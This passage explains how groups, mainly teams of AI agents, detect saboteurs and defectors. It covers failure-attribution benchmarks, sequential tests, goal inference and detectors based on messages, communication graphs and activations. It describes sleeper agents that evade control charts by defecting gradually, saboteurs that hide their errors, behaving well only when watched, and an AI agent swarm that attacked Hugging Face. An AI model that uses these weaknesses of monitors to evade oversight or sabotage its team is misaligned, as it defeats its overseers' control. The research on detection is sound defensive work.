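The two can disagree about saboteurs. Suppose only A can build a product, which is worth 12. B and C are saboteurs, and each plants a fault that makes the product worthless. A on its own is then worth 12, and every other group is worth 0.

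| Order of joining | Change when A joins | Change when B joins | Change when C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| **Difference reward** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference rewards are all 0, because removing either B or C leaves the other's fault in place. This correctly implies that expelling either saboteur alone would achieve nothing. However, a reviewer who relied on these rewards would clear both saboteurs and miss that expelling the pair would bring the payoff back to 12. The Shapley value assigns blame to both but requires more information.

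To calculate difference rewards, the reviewer needs the group's actual payoff and the payoff it would have had without each member, which means 20 hypothetical payoffs for a group of 20. An exact Shapley value requires the payoff of every possible subgroup. A group of 3 has 8 subgroups, a group of 10 has 1,024, and a group of 20 has about a million. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which members join the group reduces the work but gives only an estimate.

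For both measures, the reviewer also has to know how the remaining members would have behaved. A developer may be able to rerun a team of AI agents without one member, but an organization usually can't rerun a past project done by people.

The result also depends on whether "without" the member means removing it or replacing it with a contributor. In the public goods game with one free-rider and a fixed return per token, the group earns 116 with the free-rider and would earn 72 if it were removed. Its difference reward is therefore 44, all of which it earned for itself. If a contributor replaced it, the group would earn 128, so the free-rider's score by that comparison is −12. Expelling the free-rider would lower the group's total by 44, while getting it to contribute would raise the total by 12.

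### Failed runs of language-model teams

In teams of language-model agents, reviewers usually have a full log of who wrote what, but it can still be hard to find the error that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find such errors. They collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which the agents had to answer practical questions using tools such as a web browser.

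The Who&When benchmark defines an error as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to be correct as well, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the example with two saboteurs, this rule would identify only the one that planted its fault first.

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and labeling them according to the definition. Each was uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

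Zhang and colleagues then tried three methods, mainly with the language model GPT-4o. In the first, the model read the whole log and named the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first error it found. In the third, it repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half that seemed to contain the error, until one step was left.

Reading the whole log was the best method for naming the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. A group that used it to expel an agent after every failure would therefore remove the wrong one almost half the time. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step that caused the failure, at 14.2 percent. Accuracy fell as logs became longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

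The methods did better when the researchers added up their verdicts across many runs. In Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as having made the most decisive errors. A developer can use that result to decide where to look first, although an agent that does more of the work also has more chances to make mistakes.

### Results in 2026

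Scores had risen considerably by August 2026. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai et al., 2026) reported the highest accuracy up to then at finding the exact step in the larger part of the benchmark, 126 logs from automatically generated teams. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One.

In their method, one AI agent first turns the log into a graph. Each node represents a piece of work and records what an agent received and produced. A link connects two nodes if the later work reused something faulty from the earlier work. A second agent starts at a suspicious node and follows the links backwards, checking the original log before shifting blame to an earlier step. For example, if the final report contains a wrong total, this agent might trace the error to a figure that another agent copied incorrectly.

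The table compares this method with simpler ones and with CHIEF, an earlier graph method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Scores are percentages, and none of the methods had access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
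| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Adaptive graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

Much of the improvement came from better models. On the generated teams, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5 in the same basic approach raised step accuracy from 13.5 to 46.4 percent, and the graph added another 8.8 points. For weaker models, how the log was presented mattered more. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6 to 48.4 percent.

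The results for Magentic-One are less certain. It has only 58 logs, so a single log changes the score by 1.7 points. CHIEF has the highest agent accuracy there, but when Bakish and colleagues ran its published code with Opus 5, it identified the right agent in only 51.7 percent of cases.

Identifying the right agent is also easier than identifying what it did wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can blame the right agent for the wrong step. Such a result may be enough to decide which agent to inspect, but it is a poor basis for penalizing the agent.

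Other researchers question the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps the judgements of several annotators, because they may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores. For instance, if decisive errors tend to occur early, a method that always picks an early step will score well without using the log's content. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

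Attribution seems to be hard largely because it requires telling agents apart. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests it on 1,750 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, and excludes single-agent runs because methods already solve nearly all of them.

### Causing a failure and intending it

The agents in Who&When were trying to answer questions, and the researchers had not planted any saboteurs among them. The scores therefore measure how well a method finds mistakes, and we don't know whether it would do as well against a member trying to hide what it did.

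Even a perfect method of this kind would not reveal intent. If one agent copies a wrong figure from an outdated web page and another invents the same figure to ruin the report, they commit the same decisive error, because correcting the figure would have saved the report in either case. Telling the two agents apart requires evidence about their objectives.

A saboteur can also cause a failure without making any error that a reviewer could label. It might pass on only true information but leave out a warning it wasn't told to report, leading another agent to make the decisive error. If a saboteur plants a bug and a colleague fixes it, the run succeeds, and a review of only failed runs won't examine the log.

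## Testing a member's conduct over time

A long record is much stronger evidence of defection than a single failure, but a defector can go on doing harm while the group collects it.

Suppose a healthy member fails 10 percent of its tasks and a defector fails 30 percent. The reviewers want a false-positive rate (α) of 1 percent and a miss rate (β) of 10 percent. If they decide in advance how many tasks to look at, they need 49, and they should flag anyone who fails 11 or more. Often they could decide sooner. If a member fails nine of its first ten tasks, they have little reason to wait for the other 39.

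### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a member's record if the member is a defector, divided by the probability of the same record if the member is healthy. The logarithm of this ratio is a running score that starts at 0.

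If a defector fails 30% of its tasks and a healthy member fails 10%, each failure adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of defection. Each success adds ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25. It therefore takes five successes to outweigh one failure.

The two thresholds depend on the error rates that the reviewers are willing to accept:

upper threshold = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.50

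lower threshold = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.1/0.99) = −2.29

After each task, there are three possible outcomes. If the score is at or above 4.50, the reviewers flag the member. If it is at or below −2.29, they clear it. If it is in between, they wait for the next task. The table shows what this means for a member that is still under review:

| Tasks so far | Clear if failures are at most | Flag if failures are at least |
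|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 8 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 |
| 40 | 5 | 11 |
| 50 | 7 | 13 |

A defector's score rises by about 0.154 per task on average. By Wald's approximation, it ends at 4.50 in 90 percent of cases and at −2.29 in the other 10 percent, for an average of 3.82. The test therefore takes an average of about 25 tasks (3.82 / 0.154) to reach a decision, which is usually to flag the defector. The same calculation gives about 19 tasks for a healthy member. The fixed review takes 49 tasks, so the test needs about half as many or fewer.

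Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whether the member is healthy or a defector.

The two thresholds above are approximate because the score usually jumps past them. After four failures in a row it is 4.39, just short of the upper threshold, and a fifth failure raises it to 5.49. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that, because of these jumps, one of the two error rates may exceed its target. Slightly wider thresholds of ln(1/α) = 4.61 and ln(β) = −2.30 keep both error rates within their targets, but the test may take longer.

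Reviewers can also drop the lower threshold and keep testing indefinitely. An upper threshold of ln(100) keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1 percent however long the test lasts. With each task, a healthy member's likelihood ratio triples with probability 0.1 and shrinks to 7/9 of its value with probability 0.9, so on average it stays the same (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1). The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and makes only fair bets, and who has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. A member that defects from the start will eventually cross the threshold, after about 30 tasks on average.

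### A member that changes partway

Testing indefinitely is slow to detect a healthy member that later becomes a defector, for example because an outsider takes it over. A healthy member's score falls by about 0.12 per task, so after 200 tasks it is around −23. If the member then starts failing 30 percent of its tasks, its score takes about 180 more tasks to reach the upper threshold.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, never lets a member's suspicion score fall below zero, so a member can't build up credit through good conduct and use it to offset later defection.

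To keep the arithmetic simple, let a failure add 4 points and a success subtract 1, which is close to the ratio in Wald's test. The reviewers choose the score at which to raise an alarm. The table gives the average number of tasks before an alarm when the score starts at zero:

| Alarm at | Healthy member (fails 10 percent) | Defector (fails 30 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 350 | 19 |
| 16 points | 1,250 | 27 |
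| 20 points | 4,300 | 34 |

Raising the alarm level from 12 to 20 points makes false alarms about 12 times rarer and delays detection by only about 16 tasks. But no level eliminates false alarms. Every healthy member will eventually trigger one if the group watches it long enough, and larger groups will see them more often.

The delay also depends on when the member changes, because the alarm comes sooner if the score is already at 8 when the defection starts than if it is at zero. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that for a given average time to a false alarm, no procedure has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore compared procedures by their worst-case delay. For CUSUM, the worst case is a score of zero, as in the table. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close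 to the best possible worst-case delay when the required time between false alarms is very long.

### Reviews over a block of rounds

Reviewers can also judge a block of rounds as a whole after it ends. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied such reviews when an agent's effort determines its chance of success but the principal sees only whether the agent succeeded.

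During a block, the principal pays the agent a constant wage. At the end, the principal compares the number of successes with the number it would expect from good effort, minus a margin for bad luck. If the agent passes, a new block begins. If it fails, the penalty is closer to a suspension than to expulsion, because the two return temporarily to the less efficient terms they would have agreed on for a single round and then start a new block.

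Longer blocks of tasks make the review more accurate. Suppose a member passes the review if it fails at most 16 percent of its tasks. With 25 tasks, a healthy member that fails 10 percent on average has a 9.8 percent chance of failing the review, and a defector that fails 30 percent on average has a 9 percent chance of passing. With 100 tasks, these chances drop to 2.1 percent and 0.1 percent.

However, the longer block delays the response, so a member that defects from the start of the block can do so for 100 tasks before it faces any penalty. The delay also weakens the threat. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 25 rounds away has 78 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and a penalty 100 rounds away has 37 percent.

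Radner proved that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome. They choose a block of rounds long enough to make wrongful penalties rare, and they must be patient enough for a penalty at the end of that block to matter. In his construction, the margin for bad luck grows less than proportionally with the block's length, so a long block protects a diligent agent without giving a lazy one much room to slack.

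Block reviews also give members a reason to stop trying before the block ends. If passing requires 84 successes out of 100, a member that has 84 after 90 tasks can idle through the last ten. A member that has failed 17 of its first 60 tasks can no longer pass, so it has no reason to work on the other 40. Radner suggested rewarding successes beyond the quota and lengthening the penalty the further a member falls short. He thought these changes would help but didn't know whether they would produce the best possible scheme.

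Combining many rounds into one review may not help the group much. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compared this approach with adjusting rewards and penalties after every round based on public results. They assumed a form of pairwise identifiability, the condition from the previous section under which the group can use the evidence to tell members apart. They found that combining rounds had only a small advantage when members were very patient. Combining rounds makes the evidence more precise but requires larger rewards and penalties, which are harder to provide through transfers instead of collective losses. Earlier studies found much larger advantages in settings where such transfers were impossible.

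### Fixed and moving baselines

So far we have assumed that reviewers know how often a healthy member fails. But AI agents that learn from their surroundings may keep changing their behaviour, so reviewers need a way to tell learning from defection.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this problem with five simulated agents running the language model GPT-4o mini. The agents answered 50 questions from their memories. Forty questions had fixed answers, while the answers to the other ten changed from time to time. Each agent started with only some of the answers and learned more by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an answer they already had soon fell to about 20 percent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance.

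The researchers regularly asked all the agents the same questions and condensed their responses into one number describing the state of the group. A control chart raised an alarm whenever this number was too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period, which was either an early stretch of the simulation (a fixed baseline) or the most recent stretch (a moving baseline).

No agent was defecting, but the fixed baseline raised repeated alarms because the group kept learning and drifted away from its early behaviour. The moving baseline followed the drift and mostly avoided these false alarms.

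Next, the researchers added a sleeper agent, which behaved normally at first and later began answering with a planted phrase. When the agent switched abruptly, the chart with the moving baseline raised a clear series of alarms. When it switched gradually, the baseline shifted along with the group, and the charted number stayed mostly within its limits. The gradual switch also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the abrupt switch, but after the gradual one it declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

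CUSUM does not solve this problem. If it measures deviations from a moving baseline, a gradual change can become part of the baseline before enough evidence builds up. If the baseline is fixed, the score also accumulates changes from legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues suggest running both kinds of chart together, because one may catch behaviour that the other misses.

They also ran much larger simulations with simple programs in place of the language models. In one with 100,000 agents, 100 sleepers got their phrase into the memories of 57 percent of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without sleepers. In other runs, with a smaller set of questions, a single sleeper's phrase reached every other agent, but the rate of alarms rose by 40 to 80 percent in groups of 1,000 or more.

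The paper proves that, with a moving baseline, some gradual defection can shift the group's behaviour, up to a limit, while barely raising the alarm rate. The proof requires enough sleepers and assumes that, without defection, the charted values vary independently around a constant average. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption did not hold even in their own simulation, but they say the result extends to some processes in which successive values are related.

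The paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that every monitor faces the same trade-off and none can both accept legitimate learning and catch every possible defector. This seems plausible for monitors that track only how answers change, but reviewers can sometimes check whether answers are correct. In the simulation, 40 questions had fixed answers, and an agent that knows them has no legitimate reason to start getting them wrong. A test on those questions would not need a moving baseline, although a defector could still answer them correctly and do damage elsewhere.

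The chart also monitors the group as a whole, so an alarm does not identify the agent responsible. Giving each agent its own chart might, but every chart would have the same trade-off, and more charts would raise the chance of a false alarm.

### When the assumptions fail

Wald's test, as used here, treats each task as separate evidence, which can be a serious mistake when failures have a common cause. Suppose tasks come in batches of five, all relying on one data source that is down for one batch in ten. A healthy member still fails 10 percent of its tasks, but a bad batch now counts as five failures in a row. If the first batch is bad, the test flags the member immediately. Overall, the test flags about 14 percent of healthy members instead of 1 percent.

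Counting each batch as one observation would prevent this but would slow the decision. *Quickest Change Detection* also describes methods for observations that depend on each other, but reviewers would have to know how they depend on each other.

Changes in the tasks can cause similar mistakes. If a healthy member moves to harder work and fails 30 percent of it, the test will flag the member about 90 percent of the time, as often as it would flag a defector. Reviewers can correct for difficulty if they know it. If healthy members fail a certain task 40 percent of the time and defectors fail it 60 percent of the time, a failure should add only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the score. Reviewers can also compare members that worked on the same tasks. Radner's analysis similarly assumes that conditions vary independently from round to round and are equally favourable on average.

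Sometimes nobody knows reliably how healthy members behave. If they fail 20 percent of their tasks instead of the assumed 10, the test flags about 44 percent of them. It also clears about 88 percent of defectors that fail only 15 percent of their tasks. Reviewers can estimate the rates from past records, but those records may include undetected defectors or come from an earlier version of an AI model.

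Even with accurate rates, the test can't distinguish a defector from a healthy but less capable member that fails just as often. Reviewers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what the members write to each other.

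## Inferring a member's objective from its actions, messages and internal states

A member's failure rate doesn't show its objective, but reviewers can look for evidence of that objective in the member's actions, its messages and, if it is an AI agent, the computations inside its model.

### What a choice reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of choices and looks for a reward, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make those choices the best ones available.

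In the public goods game, suppose a member values its own tokens at 1 each and every token that another member earns at w. A healthy member that wants the highest group total has w = 1. A free-rider has w = 0, and a saboteur that values the others' losses as much as its own gains has w = −1. Keeping all 20 tokens gains the member 12 and costs the other three 24 between them, so it keeps them if

12 − 24w > 0, that is, if w < 0.5

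When a member keeps its tokens, reviewers learn only that w is below 0.5. The free-rider, the saboteur and a member that cares a little about the others would all keep their tokens in every round, so reviewers would learn nothing more from watching another hundred.

A different situation can distinguish the free-rider from the saboteur. If the group fines a member 20 tokens for contributing nothing, a member gains by withholding only if 12 − 24w is more than 20, so w must be below −1/3. The fine therefore gets the free-rider to contribute, but the saboteur still withholds. The maze with blue doors in the first section worked the same way.

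Observing a member in more situations cannot remove all ambiguity about its objective. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes no choices, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this second problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They suggested preferring rewards that make the observed choices clearly better than the alternatives. This rule is sensible, but the observed behaviour alone cannot justify it.

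### A bad objective or poor competence

So far we have assumed that members choose well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including the member's skill, habits and biases. Reviewers see only the actions that the two produce together.

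Suppose an agent can either test its code or skip the tests, and it always skips them. At least three explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Untested code | Picks the action that serves its goal best | Skips the tests |
| Tested code | Picks the action that serves its goal worst | Skips the tests |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Skips the tests |

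An agent with a bad objective can produce the same record as agents without one, and can go on doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any objective.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases, such as an agent that runs the tests 70 percent of the time. In a common model of imperfect choice, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an action equals the agent's competence multiplied by how much more it values that action than the alternative. Here that product is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An agent with a competence of 1 and a slight preference for testing (0.85) fits the record, and so does an agent with a competence of 0.1 and a preference ten times as strong.

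Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that reviewers can't identify an agent's goal just by preferring the simplest explanation of its actions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the far-fetched explanation that an agent always picks the worst action for its goal is almost as simple as the sensible one, because turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs, one in the reward and one in the planner. An explanation based on a fixed habit may be simpler than either, since it leaves out goals.

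People routinely infer each other's goals despite this result, because they rely on assumptions about how others choose. Reviewers who want to do the same for an AI agent have to get those assumptions from outside the record.

### Assumptions that break the tie

A useful assumption is that competence carries over between similar tasks. If an agent always tests its code when its own score depends on the result but skips the tests on its colleagues' modules, it is clearly able to run them. This inference still assumes that the agent wants a good score.

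Reviewers can also assume that incompetent members make mistakes roughly at random. A careless agent should then skip tests as often on harmless modules as on those where a bug would do the most damage, so skipping them mainly on the damaging ones suggests sabotage. A saboteur that knows about this check can spread its failures around, but each failure then does less harm on average.

Another approach is to change one detail of a situation, keep the rest the same, and see whether the agent acts differently. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) used this approach in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* to study whether AI models show consideration for other models. In one of their seven settings, an agent has just enough server capacity to finish its own jobs when a second agent arrives, and the first must decide whether to give up places in the queue.

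The researchers varied the model that the other agent ran on and labelled it accordingly. Averaged across settings, a model's rates of considerate behaviour towards its own family and towards other families differed by up to 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own families, while Grok 4.3 was more considerate towards other families.

The identity of the other agent therefore seems to matter, but the experiment doesn't establish why. A model might identify with its own family, or it might reasonably expect to understand and trust a similar model better. Cassel and colleagues claim to measure only apparent regard, because an agent may share its resources out of concern for the other agent or as a step towards some larger goal.

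The models' own explanations helped little. When Claude dealt with another Claude, it admitted in 10 percent of cases that it favoured the other agent and denied it in 3 percent. In most transcripts, it didn't mention the other agent's identity. For every model except Kimi K3, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning.

The same difficulty came up outside the laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. According to Cassel and colleagues, METR found that some agents had sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the benefit of others. These agents may have cared about their peers, or they may have regarded the whole swarm as themselves.

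### Good conduct under threat

In the public goods game, the fine of 20 tokens separated the free-rider from the saboteur, but it also made the free-rider look just like a healthy member. Without the fine, a member that contributes must have a w of at least 0.5, but with it any w above −1/3 is enough. In general, the more effective a threat is, the less you can infer from a member's good conduct about what it would do without the threat.

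*Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group* (Hugh-Jones and Reinstein, 2014) models what happens when the threat of punishment later disappears. Some players are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who are more willing to contribute when others do. They first play a small public goods game, which represents everyday life, and then a larger one, which represents a crisis such as a strike or a famine. Selfish players contribute nothing in the second game because nobody can punish them afterward.

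A selfish player may still contribute in the first game. If it passes for a cooperator, the real cooperators become more optimistic and contribute more in the second game. If the others can see who contributed what, passing for a cooperator also protects the player from exclusion.

For example, suppose that pretending would reduce a selfish player's payoff by 10 if the first game were as large as the second, and by proportionally less if it were smaller. Keeping the others optimistic adds 2 to the player's payoff, so when contributions are anonymous, it pretends only if the first game is less than a fifth of the size of the second. If contributions are identifiable and avoiding exclusion adds another 4, it pretends whenever the first game is less than three fifths of the size. Between a fifth and three fifths, selfish players therefore pretend unless contributions are anonymous, in which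 case the group can learn how many players are selfish but not which ones.

Hugh-Jones and Reinstein prove that such a range exists in their model. Knowing the number of selfish players doesn't always help the group, because learning that there are many can discourage cooperators. Knowing the number raises contributions on average only if learning that there are few increases them by more than learning that there are many reduces them.

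They then tested the idea with 150 people at the University of Jena. In each repetition, three of the five members of a group could contribute up to 4 units each to a small project. The other two saw the contributions, and each could vote to exclude one of the three from a larger project, where everyone could contribute up to 10 units. The computer picked one of the two votes at random and carried it out.

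Half of the participants always played with identified contributions, so voters could see which member gave least. The other half played with anonymous contributions, where voters saw the three amounts but not who gave them, so a vote to exclude targeted one of the three members at random. The researchers reshuffled the groups after each repetition.

When contributions were identified by member, a member that contributed nothing had a 72 percent chance of being excluded, compared with 5 percent for one that contributed 4.

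| | Anonymous | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution to the small project (0 to 4) | 2.14 | 2.42 |
| Average contribution to the large project (0 to 10) | 4.34 | 2.89 |
| Share of the variation in large contributions that small ones explain | 31% | 3.3% |
| Correlation between participants' predictions and actual large contributions, late in the session | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Members gave slightly more under threat, but the amount they gave then barely predicted what they would do next. Other participants, who were paid for accurate predictions, also learned little from it. Votes to exclude someone also poorly predicted how much that person would have contributed to the large project.

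The gap remained, at 60 percent of the variation against 5.8 percent, when Hugh-Jones and Reinstein left out the members who had contributed least. Those members could have produced the gap if they expected to be excluded and didn't take their second decision seriously. The effect on cooperation is less certain. With each session counted as a single observation, the difference in contributions to the large project had a p-value of 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

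The experiment suggests a dilemma for a group that wants to expel defectors. Anonymous contributions are informative, but the group can't use them to identify anyone. If it traced them and members found out, they would start giving to avoid exclusion, and their contributions would stop being informative. A long clean record under close supervision may therefore be weaker evidence than a short one from when the member believed nobody was checking.

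### Treating harm to the observer as defection

Some detectors for AI agents judge each action by its effects, without inferring the agent's objective. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), for example, every agent has a neural network that predicts defection by the others.

The network receives what the observing agent can see and what the other agents, except the target, are doing. It assigns a probability to each action the target could take. Training pushes it to give high probabilities to the actions that would leave the observer with the lowest reward, while a second training term keeps the probabilities from concentrating on one action too soon. The target counts as having defected if the probability of its actual action is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible actions, which is 25 percent when there are four.

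The observer can then give up some of its own reward to punish the target, with harsher penalties for worse actions. In a version of the public goods game where each agent had 1 unit to contribute, agents that contributed nothing received the full penalty, those that contributed 0.1 received 79 percent of it, those that contributed 0.2 received 70 percent, and those that contributed everything received none.

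This worked well in the games the researchers chose. In one, two agents are each assigned a colour and collect coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Agents with the trained predictor learned to leave each other's coins alone and scored about 24.6 together. When the researchers replaced the predictor with an untrained network, the total fell to 0.01.

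In this game the two standards agree, because taking the other agent's coin lowers both the group's total and the observer's reward. They can conflict if, for example, a colleague runs an urgent job that is worth 10 to the group but delays the observer's own work and lowers the observer's reward by 1. The colleague serves the shared payoff, but a well-trained predictor would flag it. The predictor would also miss a saboteur that ruins a third member's work and leaves the observer alone, or a colluder that does the observer favours.

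Another problem with the threshold is that at least one action exceeds it unless all the probabilities are equal, because they add up to 1. If two actions are both good for the group but one is slightly worse for the observer, the predictor labels that one as defection. That action also receives the full penalty whenever the observer decides to punish, because the size of the penalty depends on the ratio of an action's probability to the highest probability.

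Tang and colleagues report how much the agents earned and how often they punished, but no false-positive or miss rates. They tested the method against agents that always defected, always cooperated or acted at random, and against learning agents. None of the fixed opponents was designed to hide its defection.

### Scoring what members write

Reviewers can judge the messages that AI agents exchange when they work together. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) presents a detector for debates in which several language-model agents discuss a question over a few rounds and then settle on an answer.

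The detector is a small language model that reads the question, a summary of the debate so far and one agent's latest message, and produces a single credit score. Feng and Pan trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of messages, each with a good and a bad response in the same context. For each pair, the main part of the training tries to minimise

−ln(1 / (1 + e^−d))

where d is the score of the good response minus the score of the bad one. If the good response scores 2 points higher, this loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. Another term compares the good response with a reference answer, to stop the detector from rewarding messages that are persuasive but wrong.

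During a debate, each agent that has the detector scores everyone's messages. After every round, it blocks the k lowest-scoring agents for the rest of the debate. Other agents may still listen to them, so blocking does not expel them from the group.

The rule always blocks the k agents with the lowest scores, however high those scores are. In a debate among eight healthy agents with k = 1, an agent with the detector would therefore block between one and three of them in three rounds. How many healthy members it blocks depends partly on how well k matches the number of defectors, which a group usually doesn't know.

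Feng and Pan report in their abstract that detection is close to 100 percent within two rounds, but the figures are lower in their comparison with other detectors. Across six sets of questions, 85.9 to 92.1 percent of their detector's classifications were correct, with false-positive rates of 8 to 13 percent and miss rates of 9 to 14 percent. The debates in this comparison had five healthy agents and three defectors, a far higher proportion of defectors than most groups would expect.

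The researchers created the defectors by instructing agents to argue for wrong answers or manipulating them into doing so. They labelled the training debates by whether the final answer was correct, so the detector learned to recognise bad answers. It has no obvious way to tell a saboteur from an honest agent that is mistaken. A saboteur that answers correctly until an important question comes up would also score well until then.

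The healthy debaters and the defectors also ran on different language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, so the detector may have succeeded partly by telling the two models' writing apart. That wouldn't help against a defector that runs on the same model as everyone else.

Feng and Pan tested the detector on six types of attack, three of which were absent from its training. By the third round, the groups answered 83 to 88 percent of questions correctly under the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 90 to 94 percent under the familiar ones and 97 to 98 percent without any attack. The detector therefore gave useful protection against unfamiliar attacks. Those attacks were also stronger to begin with, so the gap may not be due to their novelty alone. Feng and Pan also argue that the method would catch defectors that mislead the group gradually, but they report no experiment on this.

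### Using the pattern of communication

Graph-based detectors analyse both the messages and who sends them to whom. Each agent is a node, and links connect agents that exchange messages. A graph neural network starts with a numerical description of each agent, repeatedly combines it with the descriptions of the agent's neighbours, and then classifies the agent as healthy or malicious. This can reveal a false claim spreading from one agent even if no single message looks suspicious.

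Two examples are G-Safeguard, which learns from graphs in which the malicious agents are labelled, and BlindGuard, which learns without such labels and looks for agents that stand out. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own detector, AcMAS, which reads agents' internal states. The table gives the ranges across five kinds of test, in percent. Agents in a synchronous group all act in shared rounds, while each agent in an asynchronous group acts when its own task is ready.

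| Detector | False positives, synchronous | Misses, synchronous | False positives, asynchronous | Misses, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 20–26 | 18–22 | 45–50 | 45–51 |
| BlindGuard | 30–35 | 37–41 | 52–56 | 58–63 |
| AcMAS | 4–6 | 5–7 | 5–7 | 6–8 |

In asynchronous groups, G-Safeguard did hardly better than a coin toss, and BlindGuard flagged healthy agents more often than malicious ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that agents act in rounds. When messages arrive late and some agents act several times while others wait, the graphs no longer resemble those used in training.

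These figures deserve some caution because they come from researchers proposing a rival method. The graph-based detectors' results also varied widely between runs. Feng and Pan, who were promoting a different rival method, also found G-Safeguard weak, with 68 to 73 percent of its classifications correct.

### Reading internal states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. AcMAS takes the last layer's activations when an agent finishes a response. The model computes these activations from all the preceding text, so they summarise the agent's whole context, including its instructions and the messages it has received.

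The detector first collects activations from runs with only healthy agents, scales each set to the same length and averages them. The result is a prototype of normal reasoning. It then measures how far an agent's current activations point away from that prototype:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between them

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. AcMAS flags an agent when the distance exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. Building the prototype requires no examples of defectors, and about 50 healthy runs worked nearly as well as 100.

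Choosing the threshold still required labelled examples of compromised agents. Lowering it to 0.08 raised the false-positive rate to 12 percent, and raising it to 0.16 raised the miss rate to 15 percent. The best value varied only slightly by type of attack, from 0.10 to 0.14, which is some evidence that one threshold can work for several types.

AcMAS's error rates in the table are much lower than those of the other detectors, but AcMAS checks an agent each time it acts. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, a healthy agent has a 64 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once in 20 checks if errors are independent. Errors on the same agent are probably correlated, so the true figure could be lower.

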